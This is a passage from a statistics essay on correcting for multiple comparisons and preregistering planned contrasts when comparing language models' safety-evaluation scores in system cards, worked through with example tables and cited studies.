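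A measure of size avoids the dependence on sample size that Richter criticises. *Custom contrast testing* (Guggenmos, Piercey and Agoglia, 2018) addresses this problem in accounting research, where the usual measure is q², the share of the variation between groups that the contrast does not account for. In the four-model example, q² is 8/20, or 0.40, whether there are 300 runs or 1,000. However, q² has no natural cut-off. Buchanan, Dodgson and Piercey (2025) note in *What Are Good Values of q2?* that researchers had no guidance on which values are good. They asked experimental accounting researchers to rate how well contrast weights fit plots of means, and the ratings depended partly on how the graphs presented the data and on who was judging.

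For the API column of the Fable 5.1 table, q² is about 0.09, so the gap between Fable 5.1 and the incumbents' average accounts for about 91% of the variation between the five models. The remaining variation, among the incumbents, is still highly significant. Reporting only the significance test would make the incumbents sound very different from one another, although their rates all lie between 96.34% and 97.09%. Readers would learn more from those four rates, printed next to the contrast, than from q² or the significance test.

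## All-pairs scorecards, their false positives and the available corrections

K models make K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so the number of comparisons on an all-pairs scorecard grows much faster than the number of models. Four models make 6 pairs, and twelve make 66. Someone who scans the scorecard for striking gaps has in effect tested every pair, even if they mention only one.

### How fast false positives accumulate

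If m tests are independent and no real differences exist, the chance of at least one false positive at the 0.05 threshold is 1 − 0.95^m. This formula gives too high a figure for all-pairs comparisons, where people often use it, because comparisons that share a model tend to produce their false positives together.

| Models | Pairs | Chance of a false positive if tests were independent | Actual chance for equally safe, equally precise models |
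|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 26% | 20% |
| 5 | 10 | 40% | 29% |
| 6 | 15 | 54% | 37% |
| 12 | 66 | 97% | about 70% |

OnlineStatBook's *All Pairwise Comparisons Among Means* gives the 70% figure. The other figures in the last column follow from the distribution of the difference between the highest and lowest of several sample means.

Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four models with the same underlying accuracy answering the same 400 questions, and repeated the simulation 2,000 times. At least one of the six uncorrected tests was significant in 19.2% of the repetitions, compared with the 26.5% expected if the tests were independent. The Bonferroni correction reduced the rate to 4.2%.

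Mandujano Reyes attributes the gap between 19.2% and 26.5% to correlation between the tests, and mentions that the simulated models' scores had a correlation of 0.5 across questions. But the tests would be correlated even if the models' scores were unrelated, because 12 of the 15 possible pairs of comparisons share a model. The theoretical rate is 20% whatever the correlation between the models' scores, as long as it is the same for every pair of models and the tests take it into account.

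These rates are worst cases. A false positive can occur only where two models are truly equal, so if some models differ, fewer comparisons can produce one.

Some analysts try to limit false positives by running an overall F-test first and comparing pairs only if it is significant. With six groups, the error rate can still reach about 29%, according to a 1986 result by Hayter cited in the University of Queensland's *Multiple Comparisons*. The worst case is one model that differs greatly from five equal ones. The outlier almost always makes the F-test significant, so the test does not protect against false positives in the ten comparisons among the other five. A safety table with one unusual model, like the API column for Fable 5.1, is close to this case.

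### Bonferroni and Holm

Most corrections keep the estimate and its standard error unchanged and only raise the cut-off for the test statistic. Huang's University of Chicago lecture slides, *Multiple Comparisons*, present Bonferroni, Tukey and Scheffé in this form. The higher cut-off also replaces 1.96 in the confidence intervals, widening them so that together they all contain their true values in at least 95% of repetitions.

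Bonferroni's method divides the threshold by the number of tests. It works because the chance of at least one of several events is never more than the sum of their separate chances. Ten tests at a threshold of 0.005 therefore have a family-wise error rate of at most 5%, however strongly they are correlated. The cut-off for ten tests is 2.81. The method applies to any list of contrasts, including weighted averages, if the analyst fixes the list in advance. Huang warns that it often becomes too strict when there are more than about ten tests.

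Holm's method uses the same idea but relaxes the threshold as it goes. Mandujano Reyes provides a real example with six open models that answered 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. The models are small and date from 2023 and early 2024, and the test measures accuracy and not safety, so the example is useful here only for its arithmetic. The six models make 15 pairs, and five of them are significant without correction. Holm's method starts with the smallest p-value:

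1. The smallest is below 0.001. The threshold is 0.05/15 = 0.0033, so the difference is significant.
2. The next is 0.001, and the threshold is now 0.05/14 = 0.0036. This difference is also significant.
3. The next is 0.003, below 0.05/13 = 0.0038, and is significant too.
4. The next is 0.009, which is above 0.05/12 = 0.0042. The procedure stops, and this difference and all the remaining ones count as not significant.

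Three of the five differences remain significant. To see why the relaxed thresholds still control false positives, suppose m₀ of the null hypotheses are true. Before its first false positive, Holm's method has rejected only false null hypotheses, so at least m₀ hypotheses remain and the threshold is at most 0.05/m₀. A false positive therefore requires at least one of the m₀ true hypotheses to have a p-value below 0.05/m₀, and by Bonferroni's argument the chance of that is at most 5%.

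Bonferroni's method finds the same three differences in this data, but Holm's can find more. If a new model's comparisons with four incumbents had p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.030, only the first would be significant under Bonferroni's threshold of 0.0125. Holm's thresholds would be 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, and all four comparisons would be significant. Holm's method never finds fewer differences than Bonferroni's and needs no extra assumptions. But it does not give a single margin of error that the developer can print next to every difference in a system card.

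### Tukey's method for all pairs

Tukey's method is designed for all-pairs scorecards. When all scores are equally precise, no gap can be significant unless the gap between the highest and lowest models is. The analyst therefore only needs to know how large that gap is likely to be by chance when all K models are equal. The gap divided by the standard error of one mean is called the studentized range. For five equal models and large samples, it exceeds 3.86 in 5% of repetitions. The standard error of a difference is √2 times that of one mean, so the cut-off for a pair is 3.86/√2 = 2.73 standard errors of the difference.

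Tukey's method is slightly less strict than Bonferroni's cutoff of 2.81 because it uses the actual overlap between comparisons. The difference can matter in a close case. Mandujano Reyes fitted a mixed model, which pools the random variation across all the pairs, and got a p-value of 0.0034 for the comparison between Yi-6B and Mistral-7B-v0.1. That just missed Bonferroni's threshold of 0.0033, while Tukey's method gave a corrected p-value of 0.04.

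Mandujano Reyes recommends an overall F-test before any pairwise comparison, but OnlineStatBook sees no reason to require one before Tukey's method.

The results of an all-pairs analysis can look contradictory. In the MMLU-Pro data, Mistral-7B-v0.1 is significantly better than Yi-6B, yet Yi-6B-Chat is not significantly different from either. These results are consistent because "not significantly different" does not mean "equal". As OnlineStatBook explains for a similar case, the tests have merely failed to show where the middle group lies. A developer who sorts models into tiers by significance will often run into this problem.

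### Dunnett's method for one model against the rest

A developer comparing its new model with each of four existing models needs only four comparisons and can ignore the six among the existing models. Dunnett's method is designed for experiments in which several treatments share one control group. In a safety evaluation, the new model takes the place of the control because it appears in every comparison.

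The University of Virginia Library's *Understanding Dunnett's Test* explains how to find the cut-off by simulation. The analyst repeatedly draws a set of correlated test statistics and records the largest from each set. The statistics are correlated because every comparison uses the same control, and the correlation is 0.5 when the groups are the same size. After 10,000 draws, the cut-off is the value that 5% of the recorded statistics exceed. For one-sided tests with 30 observations per group, the cut-off was 1.68 for one comparison, 2.28 for five and 2.49 for ten.

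The article began with a question from chemistry students who had added one compound to their analysis and found that an earlier result was no longer significant. The estimated effect had not changed, but the extra comparison had raised the cut-off for significance. A developer would have the same problem if it added a little-used model to its list of existing models. The developer should therefore choose the models that matter to customers, and do so before the test.

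For two-sided tests with four comparisons, Berry College's *Critical Values of the Dunnett Test* (2026) gives cut-offs of 2.52 with 50 degrees of freedom and 2.48 with 100. The cut-off for very large samples is 2.44. It is lower when the new model has the least precise score, as Fable 5.1 does, because the four comparisons are then more strongly correlated.

The argument for testing against a single model is well established in machine learning. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, criticised researchers who compared seven algorithms with 21 separate t-tests and then listed which had beaten which. He advised against comparing all pairs when the question is whether a new method is better than existing ones. For five classifiers, his tables give a cut-off of 2.73 for all pairs and 2.50 for Bonferroni-corrected comparisons with a control. He treated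 each data set as one observation and compared ranks, but the argument about the number of comparisons applies equally to prompts and harmless response rates.

On MMLU-Pro, Mistral-7B-v0.1 beat Qwen1.5-7B-Chat by 3.7 points with a p-value of 0.009, which is not significant after correction for 15 comparisons. If the analyst had chosen in advance to compare only Mistral-7B-v0.1 with the other five models, the Bonferroni threshold would have been 0.01 and the difference would have been significant. The analyst can't use that threshold if they chose the model after seeing that it scored highest, because the choice would then depend on all 15 comparisons.

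### Scheffé's method for any contrast

Bonferroni's, Tukey's and Dunnett's methods all need a list of comparisons that does not depend on the results. Choosing a contrast after looking at the data, such as the average of the two highest-scoring models against the average of the two lowest, is known as "data snooping" (Huang). Scheffé's method allows this because it covers every possible contrast, of which there are infinitely many.

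It can do so because the overall F statistic limits how large any contrast's test statistic can be. For K models,

|t| ≤ √( (K − 1)F ).

With equal samples, a contrast whose weights are the observed deviations from the average reaches this limit exactly. In the earlier example with rates of 96%, 94%, 92% and 90%, those weights were 3, 1, −1 and −3. If the most extreme contrast exceeds a cut-off only 5% of the time, any contrast that a developer might pick exceeds it at most 5% of the time. The cut-off is therefore the square root of the product of K − 1 and the 5% cut-off for F. For five models and large samples, this is √9.488 = 3.08.

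Huang's main example is a six-treatment experiment on competition between grass and weeds. One of three planned contrasts has a test statistic of 2.65. This just exceeds Bonferroni's cut-off for three tests (2.64, corrected p = 0.0485) but is well below Scheffé's (3.72, corrected p = 0.27). An analyst could therefore report a difference only if they had planned the contrast before seeing the data. The University of Texas at Austin calls Scheffé's method "expensive insurance" when there are few comparisons.

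Scheffé's method is also a poor choice for an all-pairs scorecard because its intervals are wider than Tukey's. In one example from *Scheffe's method*, in the statistics handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Tukey's interval for a difference runs from 1.13 to 5.31 and Scheffé's from 0.95 to 5.49. NIST recommends Scheffé's method when many contrasts beyond simple pairs might be of interest.

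Nobody planned the four Fable 5.1 contrasts in advance, so Scheffé's cut-off is appropriate. The gap between Fable 5.1 and the incumbents' average (test statistic 5.6) and the gap between the two pairs of incumbents (5.5) both easily exceed it. The difference between Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 (2.95) falls below it.

Scheffé's method covers only contrasts within one set of scores. It doesn't correct for a developer who reports the better of the API and Claude.ai results, or who searches all the evaluations in a two-hundred-page system card.

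### The cut-offs compared

The table below gives the cut-offs for five models, with large samples, tests in both directions and a family-wise error rate of 5%.

| Procedure | What it covers | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| One planned test | A single contrast | 1.96 |
| Dunnett | The new model against each of four incumbents | 2.44 |
| Tukey | All ten pairs | 2.73 |
| Bonferroni | Any ten tests on a fixed list | 2.81 |
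| Scheffé | Every possible contrast | 3.08 |

Holm's method has no single cut-off. For ten tests it begins at 2.81 and can fall as low as 1.96 for the last one.

In the API column for Fable 5.1, nine of the ten pairs have test statistics above 1.96, the uncorrected 5% threshold, if each ± is half the width of a 95% interval and the models' results are independent. The exception is Fable 5 against Mythos 5. With Tukey's or Bonferroni's correction, the 0.27-point gap between Sonnet 5 and Fable 5, which has a test statistic of 2.05, is no longer significant, but the other eight differences are.

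All four comparisons that involve Fable 5.1 have test statistics of at least 4.4, so they are significant whichever correction is used. The correction does change the margin of error. Fable 5.1 scored 1.67 points below Opus 5, with a margin of 0.75 for a single planned comparison. Tukey's method widens the margin to 1.04, so the interval runs from −2.71 to −0.63.

### What the corrections cost in test items

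A higher cut-off means that a developer needs more items to detect the same difference. Let δ be the true difference, σ² the variance of a single run, and w the sum of the squared weights in the contrast. With n runs per model, the standard error is σ√(w/n). If z is the cut-off, a test has 80% power when the true difference is z + 0.84 standard errors from zero, because a normally distributed estimate then exceeds the cut-off 80% of the time. Solving for n gives

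n = wσ²(z + 0.84)² / δ².

A comparison between two models has weights of 1 and −1, so w = 2. A comparison between a new model and the average of four incumbents has weights of 1 and four times −¼, so w = 1.25. For models with harmless response rates near 96% and a true difference of one percentage point, the formula gives these numbers:

| Test | w | Cut-off | Items per model | Relative to the planned pooled contrast |
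|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model against the average of four incumbents, planned | 1.25 | 1.96 | 3,800 | 1.0 |
| New model against one incumbent, planned | 2 | 1.96 | 6,000 | 1.6 |
| New model against the average, chosen afterwards (Scheffé) | 1.25 | 3.08 | 7,400 | 2.0 |
| New model against each incumbent (Dunnett) | 2 | 2.44 | 8,300 | 2.2 |
| Any pair on the scorecard (Tukey) | 2 | 2.73 | 9,800 | 2.6 |

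A pair tested with Tukey's method needs about 2.6 times as many items as the planned contrast. The correction for multiple testing multiplies the number of items by 1.6. Comparing the new model with one noisy score instead of an average of four multiplies it by another 1.6, which would apply even without the correction. The item counts assume independent runs. If all models are tested on the same items and every pair of models is equally correlated, the counts fall but the ratios stay the same.

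The developer can also run the new model more often than each incumbent. Dunnett's method has more power if the shared group gets √k times as many observations as each of the k groups it is compared with, according to 2021 work by Neuhäuser and colleagues cited by the University of Virginia Library. With four incumbents, the new model would get twice as many runs as each incumbent.

The factor of 2.6 assumes that both tests are detecting a difference of the same size, but they estimate different quantities. One compares the new model with an average of existing models, and the other compares it with one particular model. A developer who needs to know how the new model differs from its predecessor can't save money by testing against the average instead.

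### A pairwise difference that the average hides

The MMLU-Pro data include a case where the pairwise comparison is more informative. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, the successor to Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, answered 27.8% of the questions correctly.

| Compared with | Accuracy | Lead of Instruct-v0.2, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 29.1% | −1.3 |
| Yi-6B-Chat | 27.1% | 0.7 |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 25.5% | 2.3 |
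| Yi-6B | 25.3% | 2.5 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 23.8% | 4.0 |
| Average of the five | 26.2% | 1.6 |

The successor beat its predecessor by 4.0 points, with a standard error of 1.26 points. The test statistic is 3.2, so the difference remains significant after a Bonferroni or Holm correction for all 15 pairs.

Mandujano Reyes does not test the lead over the average, but the published standard errors of the 15 pairwise differences are enough to calculate it. If Vᵢⱼ is the squared standard error of the difference between models i and j, the variance of any contrast is

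Var(ψ̂) = −Σ cᵢcⱼVᵢⱼ,

where the sum runs over all pairs of models. With a weight of 1 on the successor and −0.2 on each of the other five, the standard error is 0.99 points. The estimated lead is 1.6 points, with a 95% interval from −0.3 to 3.6 and a p-value of about 0.10. A simpler calculation gives almost the same standard error. It assumes compound symmetry, which means that all models have equally variable scores and every pair of models is equally correlated across items.

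So a developer who had planned only the comparison with the average would have reported no significant improvement, even though the new model was clearly better than the one it replaced. The average includes Mistral-7B-v0.1, which scored higher than the new model, and two Yi models and a Qwen model that the new model's users may never have considered.

The required sample sizes are also reversed, with the pooled contrast needing more questions. If the observed differences were the true ones, testing the new model's lead over the average with 80% power would take about 4,300 questions, while comparing it with its predecessor would take about 2,000, even with Tukey's cut-off for six models. The second figure is probably too low, since a difference that stands out among 15 is likely to be partly luck. But the example shows that the pooled contrast needs fewer questions only when the new model's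 lead over the average is not much smaller than its lead over the incumbent of interest.

### What the available software does

Analysts can apply most of these methods with standard software. In R, a programming language for statistics, the University of Virginia Library uses the package multcomp for Dunnett's method, and Huang uses emmeans for contrasts with Bonferroni's, Tukey's or Scheffé's correction. Huang also shows that Scheffé's method is easy to get wrong. Unless the analyst specifies the number of groups minus one and requests the results in a particular way, emmeans treats the contrast as the only one possible and applies no correction. For the nitrogen effect in the grass experiment, it then gives an interval from 32.9 to 41.8 instead of 29.5 to 45.3, but still labels the result "scheffe".

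Tools made for language model evaluations have so far concentrated on scorecards. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a Python library that reads a table of item-level results. One of its functions compares every pair of models and corrects for all the comparisons, including those the user doesn't intend to report. The user can choose Holm's method or the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the significant results. None of the library's six functions calculates a planned contrast across several models, but a user could produce one by subtracting the incumbents' average score from the new model's score on each item and using the library to calculate a confidence interval for the mean difference.

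Chandrahas demonstrates the library on nine models' published scores on MMLU, the 14,042-question predecessor of MMLU-Pro. The nine models make 36 pairs. After Holm's correction, three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking are not significant. One is Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 0.8-point lead over GPT-4o, with a corrected p-value of 0.065.

That gap has an uncorrected p-value of about 0.03, so it would have been significant as a single planned comparison. Chandrahas had only the overall scores, so had to treat the models' results as independent. A paired test on item-level results would probably have been more sensitive and might have found more of the gaps significant.

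The false discovery rate is a reasonable target for exploring a large scorecard to find differences worth a second test. The University of Virginia Library recommends it for exploratory work because it gives more power than controlling the family-wise error rate. It is less suitable for a developer's main safety claim. If a developer reports twenty significant improvements with a false discovery rate of 5%, about one is likely to be false, and the results don't show which one.

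### Why developers should still publish scorecards

A planned contrast answers the developer's question, but customers often have a different one. A company that uses Sonnet 5 wants to know how Fable 5.1 compares with Sonnet 5, and the average of four incumbents is of little use to it. *Benchmarking in Optimization*, a survey by Bartz-Beielstein, Doerr and colleagues (2020) of how researchers test optimisation algorithms, says that a main purpose of comparing several systems is to show where each is strong or weak and help people choose the most suitable one for their problem. The survey is more cautious about comparisons that aim to find a winner, because they can encourage developers to fit their algorithms too closely to the test problems.

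The company with Sonnet 5 also has less need for a correction than someone who scans the whole table, because it chose which row to look at before it saw the results and is making only one comparison. A journalist who picks the most striking of the ten gaps should use Tukey's cut-off. Since a developer can't know who will read the table, it could print both margins, or at least the standard errors from which readers can calculate either.

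Scorecards also show differences that nobody planned to test. For example, a planned contrast limited to Claude.ai would have missed Fable 5.1's lower rate on the API. A difference found this way needs a stricter cut-off or a fresh test, but it can lead to a fresh test only if the developer publishes it.

Readers of a scorecard often count how many incumbents a model beats or how many evaluations it wins. They may count only the significant wins, but Demšar warns that this makes the conclusion less reliable. In his example, algorithm A scores higher than algorithm B on each of a thousand data sets, but never by a significant amount. The count of significant wins is zero, although this pattern would be almost impossible if the algorithms were equally good. A full table of scores would preserve this evidence.

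Finally, a full table lets other people redo the analysis. The calculations for Fable 5.1 were possible only because Anthropic printed a rate and a margin for every model, and the contrast between Mistral's successor model and the average of the other five needed the standard errors of all 15 pairwise differences. If a developer published only its planned contrast, readers could not replace a comparator they considered too weak. Item-level results for every model are the best format because they let readers calculate any contrast with the correct standard error. If the prompts are too sensitive to publish, the developer can release the scores under anonymous item numbers.

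## Pre-specification and whether planned tests need correction

The lowest cut-off, 1.96, is for a single contrast that the developer planned before seeing any results. A plan such as "We will compare the new model with existing ones on harmful requests" is too vague to qualify, because it could describe dozens of calculations and the developer could pick one after seeing the results.

A contrast is pre-specified if the developer records every choice that could change its result before the first run. It is preregistered if the developer also files the record in a public registry that dates it.

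### What a plan has to fix

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) proposes a template for studies of how AI agents behave. Researchers who use it record the exact model versions, the full text of every prompt, the grader's instructions and the rules for excluding answers. The table below adapts the idea to a contrast between models.

| Choice | What the developer records | What a later change could do |
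|---|---|---|
| Model versions and settings | Exact version of each model, system prompt, thinking setting, active safeguards | Show only the setting where the new model looks better |
| Incumbents and weights | Which models form the baseline and how much each counts | Lower the baseline by adding a weak incumbent |
| Items | The prompts, or the rule for drawing them | Drop a harm category where the new model does badly |
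| Grader | Version and full instructions | Switch to a grader that is kinder to the new model's style |
| Outcome | One main measure | Report refusals instead of harmful answers |
| Exclusions | How to score empty, cut-off or unreadable answers | Remove failures as technical errors |
| Direction | Whether the claim is "safer", "no worse" or "different" | Halve the p-value with a one-sided test |
| Threshold | Significance level and any correction | Let a near miss through |
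| Stopping rule | Number of runs, and when testing ends | Continue until the result is significant |

The Claude.ai results for Fable 5.1 show how much a single choice can matter. The model's lead depends on which of the three incumbents available there form the baseline:

| Baseline | Fable 5.1's lead, in points |
|---|---|
| Fable 5 | −0.01 ± 0.11 |
| Fable 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0.16 ± 0.09 |
| Fable 5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 | 0.44 ± 0.10 |
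| Opus 5 | 0.99 ± 0.16 |

A developer could justify any of these baselines before seeing the results. A developer who chose afterward could pick Opus 5 and report a one-point gain, even though the new model scores the same as its direct predecessor.

When a result is close to the 5% threshold, its significance can depend on whether the test is one-sided or two-sided. If the new model leads by 1.75 standard errors, the p-value is 0.08 for a difference in either direction and 0.04 for an improvement alone. A developer can report 0.04 if it had planned to test only for an improvement, but switching to a one-sided test after seeing which model is ahead raises the false positive rate from 5% to 10%.

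The stopping rule can raise the false positive rate even more. Suppose a developer checks the contrast after each fifth of the runs and stops as soon as it is significant at the 0.05 level. If there is no real difference, the chance of a false positive is about 14%.

Several small choices together can produce almost any result. Vaccaro ran a simulation of 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and outlier rule to study anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number mentioned beforehand. Some combinations showed strong anchoring in language models, some showed none, and some showed the reverse.

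A plan can allow for changes if it states the rule for making them. In one of Vaccaro's examples, researchers switch to harder items if a pilot test gives accuracy above 90%. Such a rule would be useful in safety evaluations, where models often score close to 100%. The template also includes a question about how many prompts and models the researchers tried before they settled on the plan, because they may have kept the version that gave the answer they expected.

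### Registering a plan for an AI evaluation

Vaccaro cites Horton and colleagues, who see little benefit in preregistering an experiment when a run costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low costs make preregistration more necessary, because a researcher can try hundreds of versions without anyone knowing. This reply is convincing for system cards, because outsiders would need the prompts to check a cheap experiment by repeating it with other settings, and developers usually keep harmful prompts private.

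A developer can register its plan while keeping it secret by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters a single character. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) used this method in an evaluation of three frontier models. The researchers locked their predictions and pass criteria before collecting data, and an automatic check compared the file with its hash at every change to the project. If they later found a flaw in a criterion, they left the original file in place. A developer would also need to publish the hash somewhere that gives it a reliable date, since it could otherwise replace the file and the hash together.

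Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, suggest a stricter safeguard for research that uses a language model to label data. The researcher registers the prompts, the analysis and a list of eligible future models, then runs the study on the first of those models to be released. Because that model does not exist yet at registration, the researcher cannot tune the prompts to it.

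The team tested the idea on tasks with known answers. In one, models had to say whether peer reviews from 2020 were written by a human or an AI. Public chatbots did not exist then, so any sizeable share of "AI" labels was an error. When a combination of prompt and settings produced a false finding with one model, it did not do so with the next model in about 73% of cases. The team then preregistered its own study. Seven combinations had produced false findings with the previous model, and six of them did not do so with the first eligible model released afterwards.

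A developer could apply this to its grader by setting the grading instructions in advance and committing to use the next eligible model as the grader. That would make it harder to adjust the grading until the new model looked safe, although roughly a quarter of the false findings still carried over.

Preregistration is starting to appear in reporting standards too. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for evaluation reports, includes the question of whether a publicly verifiable plan existed before anyone built the evaluation.

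### Why a plan cannot undo earlier selection

Training produces many checkpoints (saved versions of the model), and the developer has to choose one to release. If it chooses the checkpoint with the best score on a safety evaluation and then uses the same scores for its planned contrast, the contrast will favour the new model. Following the plan exactly does not prevent this, because the selection happens before the plan takes effect.

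Suppose ten checkpoints and four incumbents all have an underlying harmless response rate of 96%, and the developer tests each on 2,500 items. The standard error of each score is 0.39 points. If the scores vary independently, the highest-scoring checkpoint will score about 0.6 points above 96% on average. If the developer picks that checkpoint, the planned contrast with the incumbents has about a 19% chance of showing a significant improvement, compared with 2.5% for a checkpoint chosen without looking at the scores. Testing on 10,000 items would halve the excess to 0.3 points but leave the 19% unchanged, because the margin of error would also halve.

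*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) documents this kind of selection on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users vote between answers from two anonymous models. The operators let some developers test many versions privately and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

To measure the advantage, the team submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The 17-point gap was well within the margins of error, but a developer allowed to publish only the higher rating would still have gained from it. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard, but the test with identical copies is hard to dispute.

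The effect is largest when the evaluation is small. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) reports experiments with programs that repeatedly propose changes to an AI system and keep those that score best. After 19 rounds, the programs overstated the total gain by an average of 10.8 points when selecting on 16 items, 6.1 points on 64 items, and 1.8 points on 256.

Selection can also work against a new model. *When the Winner's Curse Protects* (Chen and Li, 2026) considers a developer that chose the older model on a set of items and then reuses its scores to judge an update. Luck probably raised the older model's score, and subtracting that inflated score from the update's makes the update look worse than it is. This reduces the risk of wrongly concluding that the update is an improvement, provided the developer did not also select the update on the same items.

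The safest remedy is to choose the checkpoint first and then run the planned contrast on fresh items, for the existing models as well as the new one. If fresh items are scarce, the developer can split the items it has. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes choosing a checkpoint on one half of the items and scoring it on both. Subtracting the checkpoint's gain on the second half from its gain on the first gives an estimate of the bias.

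### The dispute over correcting planned tests

Methodologists disagree about whether a developer should still correct for running three tests if it planned the three contrasts, recorded everything and selected nothing beforehand.

*Planned Hypothesis Tests Are Not Necessarily Exempt From Multiplicity Adjustment* (Frane, 2015) calls the exemption for planned tests a myth. It quotes nine articles from 2014 in which researchers left their tests uncorrected because the tests were planned or the hypotheses were specific. Planning limits which tests a researcher runs, but it does not lower any test's false positive rate.

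His main example is a study comparing an old and a new teaching method in male and female students. The researchers plan three orthogonal contrasts: the effect of the method, the effect of gender, and whether the method's effect differs by gender. If they would publish any significant result, the chance of publishing a false one can be nearly three times the rate for a single test, or 14% if the tests are independent.

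Some textbooks waive correction only for a small number of planned tests, which Frane considers inconsistent. If a 14% familywise error rate is acceptable for three tests, there is no obvious reason to insist on 5% for ten.

He allows an exception. Suppose the researchers want approval to replace the old teaching method with the new one. Approval depends only on the first contrast, and the other two add detail. Correction is then arguably unnecessary, because only one test can lead to a harmful mistake.

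In *Inconsistent multiple testing corrections*, Rubin (2024) argues that many researchers correct for multiple testing when they don't need to. Suppose a researcher tests for gender differences in attitudes to biology, chemistry and physics. The p-value for biology is 0.011, and the other two results are not significant. The claim about biology depends on one test, which has a 5% false positive rate however many other tests the researcher runs. The chance of at least one false positive across three such tests is 14%, but in Rubin's view this has no bearing on any individual claim.

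Correction can also reduce the number of claims a researcher can make. If two tests give p-values of 0.010 and 0.040, the researcher can make both claims at the 0.05 level without correction, but only the first with Bonferroni's method.

Rubin (2021), in *When to adjust alpha during multiple testing*, accepts that correction is necessary when one significant result out of several is enough to support a joint claim. He rejects it when the joint claim requires every result to be significant, and when the researcher draws a separate conclusion from each test.

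Bonferroni's method limits false positives even when some of the null hypotheses are false, so researchers can name the differences they found. A developer that corrects for three harm categories can therefore say which of them improved. Rubin goes too far when he holds that a corrected set of tests shows only that at least one difference exists, not which one. Frane (2020) had already answered earlier versions of this argument in *Misguided Opposition to Multiplicity Adjustment Remains a Problem*.

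### A release decision and a press release

The two positions lead to the same decision for most releases. In the table below, a developer has planned three independent contrasts, each with a 5% chance of wrongly showing an improvement.

| How the developer uses the tests | Chance of an error if nothing improved | Need for correction |
|---|---|---|
| One named contrast decides the release | 5% | Both say no |
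| Any one of the three is enough for release | 14% | Both say yes |
| All three must show an improvement | Far below 5% | Both say no |
| The developer makes three separate claims | 5% for each, 14% for at least one | Frane says yes, Rubin says no |

A claim that requires all three improvements needs no correction, but it needs larger samples. If each test has 80% power and the tests are independent, a model that has really improved on all three will pass all three tests only 51% of the time.

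The fourth case depends on what people do with the claims. A school that cares only about child safety will act on that result and ignore the others, so the 5% rate is the relevant one, as Rubin argues. A company that will use the model for many purposes may see three claims of improvement as evidence that the model is safer in general, so it should care about the chance that any of them is false.

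Rubin's position is harder to apply to a press release. Suppose the developer tests three harm categories, finds a significant improvement only for self-harm, and announces that the new model is safer on self-harm. If the developer would have announced whichever category improved, it was in practice following an "at least one" rule, with a 14% chance of announcing a false improvement if nothing had changed. Yet the announcement looks like a separate claim about one hypothesis, which needs no correction under Rubin's rule.

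Frane's approach is more useful here because it counts every test that could have led to an announcement. With Bonferroni's method, the threshold would be 0.017. Rubin's distinction leads to the same answer only if we apply it to how the developer chose its headline and ignore the wording. The announced gain is also likely to be too large, and correction would not fix that. If the three true gains are equal and the estimates equally precise, the largest estimate is too high by 0.85 standard errors on average. Printing all three results next to the headline would let readers see this.

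### A safety evaluation with six planned contrasts

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) provide an example of planned contrasts in safety testing in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*. They split each of 190 harmful prompts into a request, such as "write a script", and an operation, such as "exploit vulnerabilities", and translated one part at a time. They wanted to know whether models refuse more often when the request is in the foreign language than when the operation is.

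For each of two models, they planned one contrast for Spanish, one for Chinese, and one for the difference between those two contrasts. These contrasts compare versions of a prompt instead of models, but the arithmetic is the same. The table shows the differences in refusal rate, in percentage points, with p-values after Holm's correction for all six tests.

| Contrast | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek |
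|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 5.3 (p = 0.065) | 5.3 (p = 0.065) |
| Chinese | 5.3 (p = 0.065) | −0.5 (p = 1.000) |
| Spanish minus Chinese | 0.0 (p = 1.000) | 5.8 (p = 0.002) |

The three differences of about 5.3 points have uncorrected p-values of 0.013, 0.013 and 0.021. Each would have been significant as the only planned test, but none is significant after the correction. The language difference for DeepSeek remains significant after both this correction and a stricter one over all 46 tests in the main analysis.

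Zhou and colleagues also report what happens under other choices, and several would have given them a better headline:

- With their second grader, both Spanish differences are significant (p = 0.017 and 0.025).
- With unsafe answers as the outcome instead of refusals, both Spanish differences are again significant (p = 0.037 and 0.047).
- Counting ten empty answers as failures to refuse, instead of as missing, would have increased the main differences by 1.0 and 1.5 points.

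If they had dropped the other three contrasts and corrected only for the three positive differences, each would have had a p-value of 0.039.

The team fixed the six contrasts after a pilot study and recorded them in the experiment's configuration, but did not register them with a third party. Readers therefore have to rely on the team's word for when it made the plan. Its account is fairly easy to believe, because a team that rewrote its plan after seeing the data would probably have chosen one of the versions that gave significant results.

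Zhou and colleagues added two more models after seeing the first results. One of them, Mistral Small 4, refused 13.7 points more often when the request was in Spanish than when the operation was in Spanish (95% interval 8.4 to 18.9). The team correctly labels this result exploratory because they chose the model afterwards, but it is still the study's strongest evidence that it matters which part is translated. Its uncorrected p-value is below one in a million, so it would survive a Bonferroni correction for more than 50,000 tests. The true difference may be somewhat smaller than 13.7 points, because this was the largest of eight such estimates.

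### Correcting over every pair instead

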